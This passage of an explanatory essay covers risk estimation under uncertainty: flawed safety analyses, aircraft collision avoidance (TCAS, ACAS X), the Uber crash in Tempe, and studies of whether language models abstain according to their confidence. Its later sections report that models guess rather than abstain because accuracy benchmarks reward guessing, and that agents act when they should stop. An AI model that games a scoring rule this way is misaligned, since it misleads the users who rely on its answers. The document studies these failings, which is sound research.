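Suppose the estimated chance of a disaster in a safety analysis is one in a million. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and that the risk is one in a hundred if it is. The case where the analysis is sound contributes about 1 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the estimated risk were 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

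A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Even careful experts can leave out something important. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

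The paper's main case is particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year.

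That correction also shows why the formula is hard to use. The original argument was flawed, but the better argument gave a bound that was even lower. The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the risk if the analysis is wrong, which is usually the least certain number. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the total in the example would be about 1 in a million. If it could be anything up to 100%, the total could be as high as 1,001 in a million, and maxmin would use that figure.

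A second, independent argument helps even if this number remains unsettled. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total falls to about 1.01 in a million. Physicists used this approach in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes would decay, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if they were both stable and neutral, dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered this much stronger than a single argument, but still wanted an estimate of the chance that all of it was wrong. They also recommend having one team try to show that a risk exists while another assesses it objectively.

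*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on that safety case spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small mostly reflects what the theory implies, so anyone deciding whether to run the machine should pay more attention to the chance that the theory doesn't apply.

### How much should tiny probabilities count?

Ord and colleagues measure the stakes by the 6.5 billion people alive when they wrote. A one in a million chance of killing them all amounts to 6,500 expected deaths, and a chance of 11 in a million to 71,500. By expected utility, a precaution that removed such a risk would be worth a great deal. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) therefore argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability that should prompt action. Its example is the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*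 in 1986. Like most people who manage serious risks, they had to choose between acting and doing nothing without large statistical trials to rely on.

The opposing worry is called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger threatens an enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe the threat, but if you give it any nonzero probability, a large enough harm makes paying look worthwhile. The stranger can increase the threatened harm without offering more evidence. Unless the probability falls at least as fast as the harm grows, the most extreme claim can determine the decision under expected utility. Maxmin is even more vulnerable, since a single distribution in the credal set can determine the decision.

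Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the expected losses cancel out. This reply works for the pencil but less well for the mugger, whose threat is at least a slight reason to think that refusing is more dangerous than paying.

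The reply does suggest a reasonable test, which is to ask how the feared disaster would happen and whether trying to prevent it could also cause disasters. Switching off a program that detects bleeds because of some remote danger would also lead to deaths, and those belong in the same calculation. A precaution that takes little effort, such as an independent check of the safety analysis, can be justified at a much lower probability of disaster than a permanent ban can.

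*Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that Pascal's mugging has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If so, the harder problem with AI is the one the scan reader faced at the new hospital, where the range of plausible probabilities was wide and different probabilities within it justified different actions.

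## Acting under uncertainty from moment to moment in aircraft and cars

A collision-warning system in an aircraft decides again every second about the same encounter, whereas the scan reader makes only one decision about each scan. Each sensor reading changes the probabilities, and each action changes what the system can do later. Waiting for the next reading is often sensible if there will be time to act on it, but dangerous otherwise.

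### Beliefs and policies

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It has states, observations, actions and costs, as before, and adds a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in the current one. Because the sensors reveal the state only partly, the system keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for every possible state. A *policy* assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the lowest expected cost over the whole sequence of steps.

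After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief in state *s′* is

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s),

where the sum runs over the previous states *s*, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose another aircraft is above yours and is either flying level or descending towards you. The current belief gives a 10% chance that it is descending. (All the numbers here are invented.)

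1. *Predict.* Within a second, a level aircraft has a 5% chance of starting to descend, and a descending one has a 10% chance of levelling off. The chance of a descent is now 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%.
2. *Update.* The next altitude reading is lower than the last. This happens 60% of the time if the aircraft is descending and 10% of the time if it is level, because the readings are noisy. Bayes' rule raises the chance of a descent to 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.0865) = 48%.

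A second lower reading would raise the probability to 84%, while a reading that wasn't lower would reduce it to 28%. The system can discard old readings because the belief already includes their information, but it has to keep the belief. A program that reset the probability to 10% before each reading would never get above 48%, however many lower readings it received.

### From TCAS to ACAS X

Large airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems close. It is the last safeguard after flight planning and air traffic control, and it acts mostly in the final minute. Since the 1990s the system has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses fixed rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to check whether they come too close. If they do, it projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the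 pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a survey by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft has it, and about 62 times less likely if both have it and both crews follow its instructions. The survey's authors include developers of the newer system.

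The rules work less well when people don't behave as expected. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend instead, and the two aircraft collided. TCAS also raises many needless alarms. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations more than 80% of its alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

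Its successor, ACAS X, treats the encounter as a POMDP. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, describes the state with five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction to the pilot, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The transition model lets the other aircraft accelerate at random and the pilot's response time vary. A near collision carries a large penalty. Giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction carries a small one, so a needless alert counts against the system much as a false alarm does against the scan reader.

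### Computing the policy in advance

Engineers find the best action for every state by *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. In an invented example, a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction carries a penalty of 10.

Take a state at the last moment when the pilot can still respond. Saying nothing leaves a 20% chance of a near collision, for an expected cost of 200. Telling the pilot to climb leaves a 2% chance, for an expected cost of 20 + 10 = 30. The best action is therefore "climb", and the state's cost is 30.

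In one possible state a step earlier, the aircraft has a 10% chance of drifting into the dangerous state and otherwise stays clear. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 30 = 3, while an instruction has a penalty of at least 10, so the system should wait. If it could not act later, waiting would have an expected penalty of 0.1 × 200 = 20, and an immediate instruction that removed the danger would be better. A threshold calculated for a single decision would therefore make this system alert too early.

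Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number of states at up to 10 million. There are more possible flight paths than particles in the universe, but the method doesn't have to list them, because the value of each state depends only on the values of the states one step later. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes, which engineers can load onto an aircraft.

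In flight, the system looks up the penalty for each action in each possible state and averages the penalties, weighted by the probability it assigns to each state. Suppose the penalty for telling the pilot to descend is 12 if the aircraft above is descending and 10 if it is level, while the penalty for giving no instruction is 60 if that aircraft is descending and 0 if it is level. At the initial 10% chance of a descent, the average penalty is 6 for no instruction and 10.2 for the instruction, so the system stays silent. One lower altitude reading raises the chance to 48% and the average penalties to about 29 and 11, so the system tells the pilot to descend.

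This lookup is approximate because the table's costs are calculated as if the exact state will be known from the next step on. They therefore leave out the benefit of any action that would improve the system's information. This matters little here, because the sensors report every second whatever the pilot does, but it would matter for a robot that has to move its camera to see what is in front of it.

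The computed policy surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude with plenty of time left before they meet, the policy often delays its instruction until it becomes clear which one will be higher. TCAS doesn't delay in this way, so it may later have to reverse an early instruction that was in the wrong direction.

### How ACAS X compared with its predecessor

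Kochenderfer and colleagues compared an early version of ACAS X with TCAS in simulations, using recorded radar tracks and statistical models of how aircraft meet. TCAS reduced the risk of a near collision to 9.0% of the risk with no system, and ACAS X reduced it to 4.8%. They also report that ACAS X had a 40% lower overall alert rate.

| Type of encounter | Alerts from TCAS | Alerts from ACAS X |
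|---|---|---|
| Planned 500-foot vertical separation | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Planned 1,000-foot vertical separation | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Moving a threshold normally reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Here the risk and the number of alerts both fell, so the new system must have used its information better. On approaches to parallel runways, however, it raised over a third more alerts than TCAS. The engineers hadn't modelled these approaches, in which two aircraft fly close together on purpose.

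These were the developers' own simulations of a system that was still changing. Katz and colleagues describe the 15 months of tuning, the flight tests with 279 scripted encounters, and the nine months of ordinary flights across the United States that followed. The ordinary flights led to changes in the traffic warnings and the tracking of other aircraft.

### Does the policy depend on the assumed pilot?

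Dynamic programming finds the best policy for the modelled pilots and aircraft, which may be a poor policy for real ones. Kochenderfer and colleagues give an example of a simplified collision avoidance system that assumes every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. It never gives an instruction in the last five seconds before a collision, because under that assumption the pilot would respond too late, though a faster pilot might have avoided the collision. Simulated tests can miss such mistakes if the simulation is built on the same assumption.

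The developers reply, in part, that TCAS also makes assumptions, and narrower ones. ACAS X allows for a wide range of response times, and engineers can change the model and recompute the table without rewriting a complex set of rules. The developers also test the system on encounters chosen to be difficult. In one method, a learning program searches for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision.

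A system can also check its assumptions in flight. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), international rules now require a collision avoidance system to monitor whether its own aircraft is following an instruction. If the aircraft isn't, the system must use the observed climb or descent instead of assuming that the pilot will comply, which allows it to reverse the instruction. This check addresses the failure at Überlingen, and the latest version of TCAS also includes it.

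The reply is convincing for behaviour that somebody has recorded or thought of. It is weaker for new kinds of aircraft. Katz and colleagues say there is too little data on these, so engineers may have to rely on expert judgement. Both TCAS and ACAS X transmit a record of every instruction they give, so investigators can at least find out when a model was wrong.

### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

ACAS X is now in service. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows large aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the latest TCAS. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also accepted it, and that it is replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. A helicopter version, ACAS Xr, is at an earlier stage of development. EUROCAE, the European body that writes such standards, invited comments on a draft standard in March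 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026).

Interest in the helicopter version grew after a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal describes a simulation in which a prototype on the helicopter would have warned its crew of traffic 73 seconds before the collision. But neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have instructed the jet's pilots to climb or descend, because both withhold such instructions at low altitude, however accurate the estimate of the helicopter's position. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) summarises a bill that would require the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could give alerts at lower altitudes.

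### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed:

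| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

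The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, and the first failure was in the system's belief about her movement. Whenever the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history, it usually treated her as stationary, even though she had been walking steadily across the road. This is the same mistake as going back to 10% before every altitude reading.

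The software also allowed for too few of the ways she might move. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from movements tracked while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, so the gap in the model wasn't due to a lack of evidence.

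A planner that considered several possible futures wouldn't have needed to know whether the object was a bicycle or a person. Either might have continued along the next lane or crossed into the car's path. Slowing down a little would have delayed the car by a few seconds if the object stayed in its lane, and left room to stop if it crossed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car could still have stopped, within its own braking limits, if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact, when the software classified the object as a bicycle and predicted that it would stay in its lane.

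### A delay against false alarms

The rule for acting then made things worse. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which it defined as a situation that required very hard or abrupt braking. It was designed to hold back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the driver took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

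That worry was reasonable, and ACAS X also delays some alerts, but only when it calculates that waiting has a better expected outcome than alerting immediately, given the time left. Uber's delay lasted one second no matter how close the car was to a collision. At Tempe, avoiding the crash already required harder braking than the software allowed, so spending a second checking could not help the car stop in time.

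When the second was over, another rule kept the software from braking hard just to make a collision less severe. If the permitted braking couldn't prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. By a similar rough calculation, braking as hard as the software allowed from 1.2 seconds would have reduced this only to about 35, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. The looser limit that Uber later adopted would have reduced it to about 23. The rule treated all collisions as equally bad, although people are much more likely to survive slower ones.

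Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With the braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### The driver's task

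Uber relied on the driver to handle emergencies that its software couldn't. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

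Her task was also badly designed. The software didn't tell her when it began to hold back the brakes, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Nothing checked at that moment whether she was available and likely to do better than the software, the conditions given earlier for deferring a case to a person. Months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it seldom reviewed videos of its drivers. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and it is hard to keep watching a machine after long experience of it usually working (this kind of over-reliance comes up again with people who read AI systems' confidence). The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, and its failure to guard against such complacency, as contributing causes.

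### What Uber changed

Uber's later software kept an object's history when its label changed, and accounted for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that chimes if the driver looks away for several seconds.

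When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and didn't hit her. This was a fairly easy test because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased needless hard braking. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 45 miles per hour, the software would have to decide from farther away whether to brake, when its predictions are less certain.

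## Whether language models act on their own confidence

ACAS X separates its estimates from its decisions, but most language models do not. The same network produces an answer and determines whether to give it, so nothing guarantees that the model's confidence affects what it does.

### The test

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and loses λ points for a wrong answer. If its confidence is *c*, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c) · λ. That is above zero only if

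c > λ / (1 + λ),

which is Chow's rule on a different scale.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to answer | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A model that is 80% confident should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, because it would gain 0.2 points on average. It should abstain when the penalty is 9 points, because answering would lose 1 point on average.

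Researchers can therefore tell a model the penalty, vary it, and record which questions the model declines. A model that follows the rule abstains more as the penalty rises. If it declines a question at a penalty of 3, it also declines it at a penalty of 9, unless the change in penalty alters its confidence. Neither check requires measuring the model's confidence.

### Exams that reward guessing

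Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train and select models by scores that reward guessing, which is a reason to expect models to fail this test. The final version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model at this stage will state some falsehoods even if its training data contain none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could correct this by teaching the model to say "I don't know".

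But most benchmarks count only right answers, so they don't penalize wrong ones. Any guess has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

Comparing models by accuracy alone can distort the result, because accuracy treats declining to answer the same as answering wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The company's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points.

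Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question itself, such as a penalty for wrong answers or a reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer sets the same threshold. If the prompt instead includes "make your best guess", the model's guesses won't be mistaken for overconfidence. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini that instruction, it declined only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

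In February 2026, researchers tested four of the leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA. They also tried to reduce errors by having each model answer twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. The table shows the average score per question.

| | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same, with the check | Penalty of 1, rule stated | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
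| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. Under the open rubric it raised every score.

Stating the rule also changed what the models did. At a penalty of 1, mentioning the penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in every case but one. But they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

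This is good evidence that accuracy scores create the wrong incentive. It doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from that incentive and how much comes from models' inability to detect their own errors. The researchers also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that responds well to open rubrics may still have to estimate how much an error matters to the user.

### Ten models that ignored the penalty

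In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the test over a much wider range of penalties, from 0 to 100, and called their version RiskEval. The ten models dated mostly from 2025, and many were smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam.

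The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is correct, since a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the penalty should have affected whether they answered. A model that is 85% confident should answer at a penalty of 1 and abstain at a penalty of 100. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

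The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withholding an answer whenever the model's stated confidence in it was below λ / (1 + λ). The next table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 and above, with scores divided by 1 + λ to put them on one scale. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
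| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The outside rule raised the scores of all ten models, but they all remained below zero. The rule's performance is limited by the quality of the confidence estimates it uses. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was seldom close to certainty, so the rule presumably withheld almost all its answers. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence was so inflated that many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. On the easier GPQA questions, the rule again improved every model's score, averaged over all penalties, and nine of the ten ended above zero.

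I think the prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. It stated the penalty but left each model to work out the threshold, and both versions included the instruction to "provide your best answer", which could reasonably be taken as a request to answer. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, which may partly explain why their models did respond.

### Evidence that confidence does drive abstention

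Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their four-phase study used older models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and versions of Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen with 27 to 671 billion parameters.

1. *Measure confidence.* Each model answered 1,000 four-option questions with no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling.
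2. *Offer a way out.* The same questions came back with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o took it 57% of the time. Its confidence from the first phase predicted when, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.
3. *Change the confidence.* The researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it read each question. They added a pattern that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones, or subtracted it. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.
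4. *Name a threshold.* The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below some number, from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the number.

The third phase matters most because it tests cause and effect. The first two show only that confidence and abstention are correlated, and some other feature of the question might cause both. In the third, changing the model's activity changed how often it abstained, which is evidence that confidence affects abstention. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter from a change in how the model used its confidence.

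However, the researchers found the pattern by comparing cases according to the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to abstaining. The pattern may therefore partly represent an inclination to abstain, and adding or removing that inclination would unsurprisingly change how often the model abstained.

The models also did not follow the named thresholds precisely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, its instructions were to answer at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of 46% it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Some models rarely abstained. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds with the original wording of the fourth phase, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the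 most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after accounting for token probabilities, but it was worse at predicting whether the answer was right. This agrees with Kumaran's evidence, described earlier, that stated confidence reflects willingness to commit to an answer.

### Having a threshold and moving it

The two studies are compatible because they test different things. A model can abstain whenever its confidence is below 77% and still ignore the penalty for an error. That threshold is right for a penalty of about 3.3, but at a penalty of 1 the model would withhold many answers worth giving, and at a penalty of 100 it would give many that it should withhold.

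The second and third phases of Kumaran and colleagues' study show that some models have a confidence threshold. RiskEval tests whether models adjust this threshold when the stakes change, and finds that they mostly don't. The fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study falls between these tests, because the model has to compare its confidence with a threshold given in the prompt but doesn't have to work out that threshold from the penalty.

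This is only a partial explanation. A model that abstained whenever its confidence fell below 77% should have abstained on much of Humanity's Last Exam, but RiskEval's models rarely did. Some may have been so overconfident that their confidence stayed above any such threshold. For others, as with Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt may not have made abstaining a realistic option.

### How one line of formatting changed the result

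Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how much abstention depends on the prompt. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' words. Some prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%.

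The threshold hardly mattered. The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained. It includes two larger models that Moon added for comparison.

| | Rule alone, threshold 50% | Rule alone, threshold 90% | With the line, threshold 50% | With the line, threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
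| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

Without the extra line, a higher threshold made the 12 models abstain slightly *less*. The models also declined some questions at one threshold and then answered them at a higher one, which no set of fixed beliefs can justify. This happened on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for one version.

With the line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but Phi-4 had plenty of room and its rate changed by only 3 points. The small models may also have correctly estimated that nearly all their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, in which case always abstaining would follow the rule. Moon checked this with P(True), adjusted to match observed accuracy. By that measure, the models could have answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50% and got 71% of those right, but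 they answered only 7% of the questions.

The models had trouble even when they didn't need to judge their own confidence. Moon showed them an answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 reached 0.31, but neither changed how often it abstained by much when it had to decide about its own answers. Comparing a given probability with a threshold and acting on one's own confidence seem to be separate abilities.

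These are small models, and the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test did abstain more at higher thresholds. In three of the model families that Moon tested, the larger model also responded more when given the probability, so scale probably helps. The warning about measurement applies to any model. If a developer adds a sentence about abstaining and sees abstention rise, the rise may show only that the model has learned which replies are acceptable.

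Applying the threshold outside the model, using adjusted P(True), again worked clearly better than the extra line at a threshold of 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. This method also needed P(True) to be adjusted on suitable data. When Moon adjusted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on a set about more obscure facts, the models did worse at 75% than if they had always abstained.

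### Training a model to follow a stated target

Training might change a model's threshold for answering when prompting doesn't, but researchers had tried the obvious method by 2025, and the model behaved much the same whatever accuracy target it was given. The target, *p*, is the minimum accuracy a user wants on the questions the model chooses to answer. The method is to put *p* in the prompt, vary it during training, and give the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p / (1 − p) for an error.

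*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) found that a routine step in the training algorithm had erased the difference between confidence targets. The algorithm has the model try each question several times. To compare the attempts, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

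Suppose the model tries a question eight times, abstains four times and is wrong four times.

| | Target 50% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for an error | −1 | −9 |
| Group average | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| After subtracting the average | +0.5 and −0.5 | +4.5 and −4.5 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |

The penalty for an error is nine times as large at the higher target, but after the division the model gets the same training signal in both cases. This is true of every group with only two kinds of outcome. If all eight attempts have the same outcome, there is no training signal. Only groups that contain all three outcomes (right answers, errors and abstentions) preserve some information about the target, and these were rare.

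The RLEC method leaves out the division. At a target of 99%, an error then loses 99 points, so a few such questions can outweigh everything else the model is learning. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − *p*)^*b*. This scaling doesn't change the best decision, so the model should still answer only when its chance of being right is above the target, *p*. At the start of training, *b* is 0, which keeps the differences between targets large. It rises gradually to 1, where a right answer scores 1 − *p* and an error loses *p*.

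The researchers trained two Qwen3 models from 2025 and tested them on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, increased its abstention rate from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at different targets, which strongly supports their explanation.

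An accuracy of 81% is 9 percentage points short of the 90% target. That target implies a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, so the model would have scored an average of 0.81 − 0.19 × 9 = −0.9 points per question answered, and would have done better by abstaining. The larger, 30-billion-parameter model came much closer. Across all questions, it missed its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points, so its accuracy at the 90% target was at least 88%.

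That overall figure averages out large differences between kinds of question, with easier questions offsetting harder ones. On SimpleQA Verified, where the larger model was right only 8% of the time when it had to answer, it missed its accuracy targets by an average of 37 points. A user who asked for 90% accuracy on obscure facts would not get it, even though such a request matters most there.

Further tests could check whether the training still works when the prompt is worded differently. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B by a different method, using examples of when to answer at two thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, which the training hadn't included, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. Training on four thresholds made the model respond more sensibly to the threshold, but adding the same sentence again undid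 its abstention.

### Agents that act first and refuse afterwards

An agent that uses tools can cause harm directly, whereas a wrong answer does harm only when somebody relies on it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on whether they could tell when not to act. The models ranged from GPT-4o to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The test has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task differs in one respect that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. For example, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law, but a registry lists the approved version as 2025. In such cases the agent should refuse or ask a question. In 37% of the pairs, the agent can discover the problem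 only after starting work.

An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acted at random with probability *q* would pass with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models passed fewer than half. Models that were better at carrying out tasks were not consistently better at stopping when they should.

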